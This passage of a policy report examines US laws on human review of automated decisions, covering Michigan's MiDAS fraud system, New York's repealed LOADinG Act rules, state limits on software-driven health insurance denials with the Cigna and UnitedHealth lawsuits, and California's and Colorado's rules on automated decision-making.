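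The agency could also have learned from its appeals, since a large number of overturned findings suggests a problem with the rules. But it had little financial reason to investigate. The fund that receives its penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to legislative analysts whom SBAM cited.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) quotes the researcher Gilman on the lack of testing: "The citizens shouldn't be the guinea pigs in testing whether the systems work." She and other researchers worried that more states would cut human review of fraud charges, in violation of federal due process requirements.

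### New York's LOADinG Act as signed

The NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a policy that New York state agencies already had to follow, required staff to make the final decisions and stated that "automated final decision systems are not permitted." As an example, it allowed an AI fraud detection system to look for suspicious patterns and alert an employee, but not to act against a member of the public without human oversight. However, the policy did not apply to "basic automation" or simple if-then systems, and MiDAS was built from if-then rules.

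The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), which became law on 21 December 2024, set a broader rule. It covered software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, and expressly included systems that apply "predefined rules." A state agency could buy or use such a system for public benefits, or for anything that materially affects a person's rights, safety or welfare, only with "continued and operational meaningful human review."

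The act defined meaningful human review as review, oversight and control by one or more people who:

- understand the system's risks, limitations and functions;
- have training in its use;
- have the authority to approve, deny or change any decision it makes or recommends.

This definition is much better than Washington's "appropriate" oversight, though it does not mention time. It also does not make clear whether a person had to look at every case. The review applies to the "decision-making process," so an agency might have argued that checking a sample was enough.

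The act required an agency to complete an impact assessment before using a system, and to repeat it every two years and before any material change. At least one of the people responsible for the review had to sign it. The assessment included tests for accuracy, fairness, bias, cybersecurity weaknesses, privacy risks, dangers to public health or safety, and foreseeable misuse. The agency could do the testing itself or hire an outsider.

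The governor and legislative leaders were to receive each assessment at least 30 days before the system went into use, and the agency had to publish it. But agencies could redact information about fraud-detection technology, so the public might have learned least about systems like MiDAS.

The act required an agency to stop using a system only if an assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes," so inaccuracy alone was not enough. If a fraud detector wrongly accused every group at the same high rate, the agency could have published that result and kept using the detector.

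### Two repeals

No agency ever had to carry out these duties. In New York, the governor often signs a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, that will change it. The New York State Senate's *S. 822* (2025) was a chapter amendment, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in February 2025, ten months before the main rules were due to take effect. It removed the requirements for human review and impact assessments. Instead, it required agencies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions, such as hiring and promotion, and required the state to publish an annual inventory of its AI systems.

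Later that year the legislature passed the New York State Assembly's *A. 8295-D* (2025), which restored impact assessments and extended them to local governments. It only partly restored human review, which it defined and mentioned in the section on assessments but no longer made a separate condition for using a system. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Two months later she signed the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026), which repealed both requirements again.

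| Law | Human review | Impact assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Original act, December 2024 | A condition of use | Before use and every two years |
| First amendment, February 2025 | None | None |
| Expansion, December 2025 | Only within the assessment | Restored, including for local governments |
| Second amendment, February 2026 (now in force) | None | None |

The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces this history in detail. According to the sponsor's memorandum on the first amendment to the act, some of the original provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. The reasons for the second repeal are harder to establish because the negotiations were private. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the act and its amendments, blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules.

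The act's protections for public employees survived both rounds and now cover most public employers in the state. For example, an agency may not transfer duties its employees currently perform to an AI system. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, opposes these protections, arguing that they block the most valuable uses of AI in government. Unions supported them as a way to protect jobs. The protections could indirectly keep a person in charge of some decisions, but an employee can satisfy them without reviewing anything carefully, and they expire on 1 July 2028.

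### What agencies did in 2025 and 2026

With the statutory duties gone, human review in New York's agencies depends mainly on the internal policy. The state comptroller, who audits the agencies, published an assessment of the policy in April 2025. The technology office had no way to ensure that agencies carried out the required human oversight, according to NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a legal blog's reprint of the comptroller's announcement.

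Auditors found that none of the four agencies they examined had periodically checked whether its AI systems were accurate, reliable and free of bias. The prison agency used software to monitor inmates' phone calls but did not measure the software's error rate, even though a false alert could lead to an investigation. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from its AI rules because it did not consider the software to be AI. The Office for the Aging gave older people talking companion devices that only the users themselves oversaw.

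The first public inventory came out on 30 December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any programs, listing 19 in total, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The inventory omitted the motor vehicle department's facial recognition and everything the State Police use. Dru Rai, the technology office's director, told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be," perhaps because agencies had withheld some systems for safety or privacy reasons. His office had not independently validated the entries.

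Agencies can reasonably disagree about which tools "directly impact the public," so a low count does not prove that they broke the rules. But it means legislators do not know which systems need review. The law also does not require the inventory to include test results or the names of reviewers.

In June 2026 the technology office revised its policy again. It dropped a rule that had made some agencies, including the Labor Department, assess the risks of their AI tools jointly with the office. Agencies now do this largely on their own. The Labor Department uses a job-matching program from Eightfold, a company that faces a lawsuit over its screening practices, and said it had completed a risk assessment. When Gonzalez asked about that program in February, Rai said of the agencies, "they are responsible for taking the risk." The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

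### Would the act have prevented Michigan's failure?

The act as signed in 2024 would probably have prevented the worst of the harm in Michigan. MiDAS's logic trees fit the definition of "predefined rules," and a fraud finding clearly affects a person's rights. The agency could not have let the software decide alone, and would have had to test its accuracy before the launch. If the agency had tested honestly, the governor and legislative leaders would have seen a very high rate of false accusations 30 days before the launch.

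The response would then have been up to them, because the act did not require them to stop using a system with poor accuracy. It also set no penalties and gave claimants no specific right to sue. An agency short of staff could have assigned a few trained employees to approve thousands of findings a week, and they would have approved many false ones.

New York's current law would not have prevented the MiDAS failure. It requires neither human review nor testing, and its definition of an AI system excludes "pre-recorded rule-based conditional logic response systems," which closely describes MiDAS, so New York would not have had to list the program in its inventory. The employee protections use the same definition, so they would not have stopped the agency from handing fraud decisions to MiDAS either. A newer fraud detector that learns from data would meet the definition and have to be listed,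 but it could still decide cases without human review.

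## Health insurance denials that a clinician must decide

Laws in force in California, Texas, Washington and Arizona limit how far a health insurer can rely on software when it refuses to pay for care. These laws bind private companies, unlike New York's repealed rule, which covered state agencies. Their main weakness is that a clinician can sign a denial without looking at the patient's records. Patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the country's largest insurers, claiming that software in effect made the decisions. Both companies deny it, and neither case has reached trial.

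### How software enters the decision

Many insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, a process called prior authorization. The insurer mainly checks whether the treatment is medically necessary. Utilization review is a broader term that also covers checks during and after treatment.

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI scan for a patient with back pain. A typical request goes through these steps:

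1. The doctor's office sends the insurer the request and supporting records.
2. Software compares the request with the insurer's clinical criteria, such as whether the patient has already tried physical therapy.
3. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer can approve it immediately.
4. If not, it goes to a nurse or doctor, who may see a recommendation from the software.
5. If the insurer denies the request, the patient can appeal.

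The state laws restrict automation mostly for denials, because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without care, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) bars an insurer that has approved care, even automatically, from later deciding that the care was unnecessary, unless the request contained a material misrepresentation or the patient's coverage lawfully ended retroactively.

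Insurers want to automate coverage decisions because they make so many of them. In 2023, insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions and denied 3.2 million requests in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*).

### The wording of four state laws

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) has been in force since January 2025. Under it, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide what is medically necessary.

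Washington's law, which carries out the state AI task force's recommendation on insurance, took effect on 11 June 2026. AI may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. If that were the only requirement, an insurer could meet it with almost any human involvement, but the law also allows only licensed clinicians to deny care and requires them to evaluate the specific clinical issues. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, said that "only physicians should have the power" to deny care (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026), although the law also lets other licensed health professionals deny requests within their scope of practice.

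The Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 815 in 2025, and it applies to health plans issued or renewed since 1 January 2026. Arizona's House Bill 2175 (2025) took effect after 30 June 2026.

| State | Who may deny care as unnecessary | What the reviewer must consider | Automatic approvals | What the state may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Not expressly banned | The software itself |
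| Washington | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | The same three things | Expressly allowed | Policies and procedures for using AI |
| Texas | Not an automated system, "wholly or partly" | Nothing specified in SB 815 | Not banned | The use of automated systems, at any time |
| Arizona | The insurer may deny only after its medical director reviews the case | Independent medical judgment, not "solely" someone else's recommendation | Not banned | Nothing specified in HB 2175 |

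California's law is slightly unclear about whether software may approve requests. Its ban on software decisions covers only denials, delays and modifications, but the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. An approval could count as such a determination, although that sentence refers back to a rule about denying and modifying requests.

The first draft of the main rule in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would only have stopped insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. Another draft would have banned systems that suggest a denial or help make one. The final law bans an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly."

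Suppose software recommends a denial and a doctor accepts it after a quick look. An insurer could argue that this is legal because legislators dropped the ban on suggestions. A patient could answer that a recommendation the doctor simply accepted is part of how the decision was made. The Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) interprets the law as requiring a trained and qualified human reviewer, but that interpretation doesn't settle how much the reviewer may rely on the software.

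Arizona's House passed a version that banned the use of AI to deny care, but the final law does not mention AI. It regulates the medical director's conduct, so it applies equally to advice from a machine-learning model, a simple checklist or a nurse. The drawback is that it only bars the director from relying "solely" on such advice, so a director who gives the software's recommendation great weight can still claim to have used her own judgment.

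### Which software and which patients

California's rules cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool." Washington defines AI as machine learning, which leaves out programs that only follow fixed rules. Insurers there still need human review before any algorithm denies care for lack of medical necessity. But the duties to check the system's performance and open the policies to audit apply only to AI, so a fixed-rule program like Michigan's MiDAS would not be subject to them.

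California and Washington prohibit a system from relying only on group data. An insurer could use statistics from thousands of hip patients to estimate a patient's recovery time, but the system would also have to consider that patient's records. Both states require insurers to review the system's performance periodically, though neither sets a maximum error rate or requires outside testing before use.

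The laws also differ on timing. Washington's rules on who may deny care apply to requests made before treatment. California, Texas and Arizona also cover decisions about whether to pay for treatment a patient has already had.

The laws do not cover some patients. Washington's law does not yet cover managed care plans for low-income residents, though legislators wrote that they intend to extend the protections to those plans "as soon as feasible." The part of the law on public employees' plans excludes Medicare Advantage. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage and has already blocked several state-law claims in the case against UnitedHealth.

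### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," on patients' claims. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the system denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take doctors 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can read a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds, though some denials, such as those for duplicate bills, may be simple enough to check quickly.

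Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. They allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at a time "without meaningful medical review." In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided only which claims against Cigna could continue, not which side is right. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that Drozd let some plaintiffs pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests), and that he noted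 Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to revise them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

After Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, Drozd accepted the company's argument that three of the six plaintiffs could not claim PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The three included Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff.

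Her experience suggests how hard it is for patients to find out whether software was involved. SB 1120 only partly solves this problem. An insurer must describe its use of software in written policies that anyone can request. The denial letter must explain the clinical reasons, and the notice to the doctor must include the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number. But the law does not require insurers to tell patients that software was used in their cases.

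The lawsuit was still in its evidence-gathering stage in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California extended the deadlines in May, and in August the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time.

Before SB 1120, California already allowed only clinicians to deny coverage on medical-necessity grounds, according to the bill's opening summary. If the reported review times are accurate, that rule did not produce careful reviews. SB 1120 adds an explicit duty to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which gives regulators a more specific rule to enforce. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime, and the state can also impose a penalty for each failure to comply.

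### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, it estimates the number of days by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage for patients like him.

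UnitedHealth Group calls the allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). A spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth business, said the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The 90% error rate often reported for nH Predict covers only denials that patients appealed. It comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of those denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, fewer than two patients in a thousand won a reversal, and nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong.

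Potter, citing reporting by the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the software projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. The target would have left staff little room to disagree with the software, even if the company applied it to an average across patients. Australia's Robodebt staff worked under similar pressure.

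The court has allowed two contract-based claims to proceed but has not ruled on whether software replaced doctors. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that the company broke that promise. Cigna's statements about human review similarly helped the lawsuit against it proceed.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on:

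- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions;
- the savings the company expected on care after hospital stays;
- performance evaluations and pay for the staff who make care recommendations;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board.

UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the plaintiffs' theory, but it does not prove that the software caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong, since the company might previously have paid for care that patients did not need.

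The case is moving slowly, and neither side had questioned witnesses to the events under oath by 10 August 2026. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients and required both sides to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law lists four more scheduling orders from August and September. Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar lawsuit.

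### Telling a review from a rubber stamp

A name on a denial letter is weak evidence that the person reviewed the claim. Arizona used to require the medical director who made a denial to sign it (Arizona Legislature, 2025). The state dropped that requirement in September 2025, but insurers must still keep records of which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. A regulator can use those records to identify whom to question, but not to judge how carefully the director reviewed the claim.

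The time spent on each case would be more useful, especially alongside a log of whether the reviewer opened the medical records. An average can hide large differences between cases, so the regulator would need to see the individual times. Even these can overstate the time spent on review, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

An insurer's records can show how little time its doctors had for each case. A doctor who spends six minutes on each case can review 80 in an eight-hour day. If the records show 800 denials per doctor per day, the average review took at most 36 seconds. Short deadlines add to the pressure on an understaffed team. In Washington, an insurer must decide a complete electronic request within three days, not counting holidays, or within one day if it is urgent.

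A regulator should also ask how often clinicians reject the software's recommended denials. If they almost never do, the software may be excellent, or the clinicians may have stopped checking, which is plausible given automation bias (the tendency to defer to automated recommendations). To distinguish the two, independent doctors could review a random sample of denials without seeing the original decision.

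Appeals provide some of this information, but only for patients who appeal. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, about 12% of denials went to appeal and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to Potter, so appeals overturned roughly 10% of all denials. Counting those as errors, the overall error rate was somewhere between about 10%, if every unappealed denial was correct, and about 98%, if every one was wrong. But an appeal can succeed because the doctor sent in a missing document, in which case the first reviewer may have done nothing wrong.

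Washington patients who lose an appeal to their insurer can take the case to an independent review organization, which the state assigns by rotation. Its medical reviewers can override the insurer's standards if they find them unreasonable. The organization may also alert the insurance commissioner if it finds a pattern of serious misconduct, which could help the state detect superficial reviews that no single patient could prove.

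### What Washington's data can measure

Washington State now collects some of the necessary figures. Starting on 1 October 2026, its larger health insurers must report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI "aided." They must also list the treatments for which patients most often got a denial reversed on appeal.

The law does not require insurers to report reversals separately for denials made with and without AI, so the standard data cannot show which kind is more often wrong. Insurers also report how many hours they take to respond, but this includes time a request spends in a queue, so it does not show how long a doctor spent on the case. The commissioner may ask insurers for more information, including reviewers' time and workload.

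The public may see less data than the commissioner does, because the law requires the state to publish totals for requests, approvals and denials but does not specifically require it to publish the share of denials in which AI played a part.

The reports due in October 2026 cover the previous plan year, before the law took effect, so they can serve as a baseline. The first reports on a full year under the law will cover 2027 and are due in October 2028. A fall in denials would need careful interpretation, because insurers might have changed which treatments need approval. The legislature passed the bill with no votes against it, a year after it stalled over its cost to the state, according to WSHA, the state hospital association. Adding reviewers' time and workload to the reports would have taken little extra work, since insurers that process requests electronically could take much of the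 data from their own systems.

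## California's definition of human involvement and Colorado's right to human review

New rules on automated decisions take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. They bind private companies and cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care. California's rules do not apply if a competent person takes part in the decision. Colorado's apply if software influenced the decision, even if a person made the final one. Colorado also lets people who get a bad result ask for a human review.

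### California's three-part test

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules under the state's general privacy law. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement, under which a reviewer must meet three conditions:

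1. "Know how to interpret and use the technology's output." A recruiter who sees a score of 62 must know whether it is a percentile or an estimated chance of success, and what the software did not consider.
2. "Review and analyze" the output and any other relevant information. For a job application, this would normally mean reading the résumé as well as the score.
3. "Have the authority to make or change the decision" based on that analysis. A recruiter whose manager makes her interview the ten highest scorers does not have it, however well she understands the software.

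These conditions cover information, competence and authority, but not time, so a trained recruiter with full authority could still have only seconds to review each application.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered software that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision. CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) used two spreadsheet examples to illustrate what counts as replacing human decision-making. A business replaces it by using a spreadsheet to find the traits its best managers share, then promoting the junior employees who have them. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to calculate employees' final scores from their colleagues' evaluations, then decides whom to promote, has not replaced human decision-making.

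Business groups opposed the wider draft, including the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), which objected partly because it said the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The CPPA issued modified text in May 2025, and the final definition leaves out software that only assists a person who meets the three conditions. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, this brings California closer to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also focuses on fully automated decisions.

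### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the duties a business takes on when it lets software decide alone. The business must notify people before or when it collects their information, and explain on request how the software used that information. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

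A business with enough human involvement has none of these duties. National Law Review told companies they could use the technology this way and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities."

People may be better off under this arrangement if the reviewer is careful, because everyone gets a person's judgment before the decision, including those who would never have appealed. But a company saves just as much on notices and appeals if its reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. That would break the rules, since such a reviewer does not meet the test. The violation may be hard to catch, because the company first judges for itself whether its reviewer qualifies, as it would have under Washington's HB 2157, and an applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to learn that software scored her.

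Compliance with California's test is still harder to fake than compliance with the undefined "meaningful consideration" in HB 2157, because an investigator can read the training materials and ask reviewers what a score means. But proving whether someone analyzed a particular application is as hard as it is with insurance denials.

### The repeal of Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's first attempt, SB 24-205, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required deployers to assess their systems' impact. People could appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible.

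Colorado's 2024 act will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Legislators had already postponed the act's start from February 2026 to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

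The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the new law. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by then. His office published a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and scheduled a public hearing for 26 October. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

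Colorado's new law shifts from impact assessments toward disclosure, data correction and human review, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains. Little of the testing requirement remains. A developer must tell deployers about its software's "known limitations" but does not have to look for them, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose.

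### Colorado's right to review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law can apply even when an employee makes the final choice.

Someone who is refused a job, a loan or a lease, or gets much worse terms, may then ask for "meaningful human review." The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must:

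- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output targets automation bias, which neither California's test nor New York's repealed definition mentions. The ban is hard to enforce because, as with insurance denials, a reviewer who agrees with the output after careful thought looks much like one who defers to it. None of the three definitions requires that reviewers have enough time.

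The company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," which is a weaker requirement than the 2024 act's standard of technical feasibility. Having a person look at a file is almost always technically feasible, but a company can more easily argue that it would cost too much.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would make that argument harder. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, using specific evidence on factors such as the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the company's size. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing, the rules would presume that a review was reasonable.

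Under the draft, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the result, and automated decision-making software may not assist in the review. The company must record when the review took place, what evidence was available and why the reviewer confirmed or changed the decision.

One example in the draft is less demanding. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms the refusal after checking that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but does not examine the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with the law's requirement to consider the primary evidence, and it would not help a customer for whom the threshold made little sense.

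### A rejected job applicant

Suppose 87 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and the employer interviews the top ten. The Colorado Department of Law uses the same numbers in an example. One of the 77 rejected applicants has eight years of relevant experience, but the software misread the layout of her résumé and counted only three. The table shows what each state's rules would give her.

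| | California, software decides alone | California, a recruiter meets the test | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Possibly nobody | The recruiter | A trained person whom the employer designates |
| When | After the rejection, if the employer must offer an appeal and has not offered an opt-out | Before the decision | After the rejection, on request |
| With what information | Depends on the appeal | The ranking and other relevant information | The primary evidence and an account of how the software works |
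| What she can obtain | Advance notice and an explanation | Nothing under these rules | Notice, an explanation, correction of factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, a review |

According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules apply to an employer only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information.

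If the rules apply and the software decided alone, the employer must have told the applicant in advance that it would use the software. But it does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess her ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on this exception has a good reason to test its software, since it may have to show that it works.

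If the exception applies, the applicant can ask how the software processed her information and may discover the missing five years, but the automated decision-making rules do not require the employer to reconsider. If the exception does not apply, the employer can offer an opt-out instead of an appeal. She would then have had to opt out before the software processed her résumé, when she had no reason to expect that it would misread it.

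The applicant does best in California if a recruiter reads all 87 résumés before rejecting anyone. A careful recruiter would notice her eight years of experience and might interview her. If the recruiter only glances at the ranking, she is still rejected and probably never learns why.

In Colorado, the employer must give notice before using the software, which it can do with a prominent statement on its application page. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it must tell her what part the software played, how she can find out more and what rights she has. Under the August draft, it would also have to give specific reasons and disclose her score if the score was a main reason.

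She could then ask for her data and correct the missing years, but she could not demand that the score be corrected, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Under the draft, if she also asked for reconsideration, the employer would have to repeat the decision with the right information. If she requested a human review instead, someone would probably have to read the résumé, and the employer would have to answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to her case.

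An employer can take 30 days to explain a rejection and another 45 to complete the review, so an applicant who asks for the review immediately may still wait 75 days, and the job may be gone by then. The draft would put the rejection on hold during the review "where possible," but few employers will keep a position open for that long. The right is more useful to a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew a lease, because the landlord can often let the tenant stay during the review.

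### Business objections to Colorado's rules

Companies have complained most about the time they will have to prepare. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date. In that time they would need to find and train qualified reviewers and set up systems to document their work. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also criticized the Department of Law for not publishing an estimate of compliance costs.

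The department answered that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw objects that a policy statement does not bind future enforcement. The law itself offers some protection, since a company normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that the attorney general considers fixable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The staff time needed for reviews depends mainly on how many people request them. If all 77 rejected applicants requested one and each review took half an hour, the employer would need about 39 hours. If only 12% did, roughly the share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients appeal, it would need less than five hours. Training and record-keeping would add to this, and would be a greater burden on small employers, which Colorado's law also covers.

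The second complaint is about scope. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) pointed out in July that Colorado's definitions are broader than California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group, asked the department to define material influence by the degree of human involvement. It also argued that software that only picks out applications for a person to review does not materially influence a decision.

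SIFMA's proposal would move Colorado toward California's approach and give companies the same incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Sorting software is fairly harmless only if a person then looks at every application that might be refused. In the example, a person might never see the applications of the 77 people the software leaves out.

In August the department asked the public to choose between two tests for when the law covers a tool. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the choice would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The Chamber supported the test the department adopted in October, but not the presumption that came with it. Under that presumption, software materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at the output and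 the decision matched it.

Crenshaw argues, fairly, that this confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. But a company can rebut the presumption with evidence that its employee independently reviewed substantial information, and it is much more likely than the applicant to have that evidence. If the company can't rebut the presumption, it must explain the decision and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review. This is not a severe burden for a company that already reviews applications carefully.

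Two other requests from the Chamber are weaker. It wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed "if-then" criteria, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. Michigan's MiDAS was built from such rules, and it falsely accused thousands of people of fraud. The Chamber also says that the department's standards go too far because the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the law also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, understand the software's output and not default to it.

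### Consumer and labor objections

When a Senate committee heard the bill that became Colorado's law on 5 May, its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Labor groups were divided. The Colorado Education Association, a teachers' union, supported the bill, while a local of the Communications Workers of America and the Boulder Area Labor Council asked for amendments. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also asked for amendments.

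Consumer groups kept pressing after the bill passed, and in October EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the department to strengthen its rules. The graduate student Kerry Thornhill argued in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed the same month, that a right to review must let the person identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong with it, not just invite them to appeal.

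The October draft would give people their final score or rank and name the sources of their data, which businesses want to keep confidential. Crenshaw warns that competitors or fraudsters could use the scores to work out how a model operates, and that companies that buy data through several vendors may be unable to trace every source. The Chamber would disclose only categories of data. A category such as "employment history" would be useless to the applicant in the example, who needs to see that the software recorded three years instead of eight. One score reveals little about a model, but someone who collected thousands could learn more.

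The law has other gaps that the rules cannot close. It excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology from consequential decisions, so a company or agency could argue that the law does not cover a system like MiDAS. Health care providers and insurers covered by the federal medical privacy law are largely exempt, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.

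Rejected applicants cannot sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. They can still sue under existing laws, including the state's ban on discrimination, but misreading a résumé is not usually discrimination. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the new work, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report annually on enforcement actions and on how many companies got time to fix violations. The law does not require anyone to report how many people asked for a human review or how often a review changed the decision.

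## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

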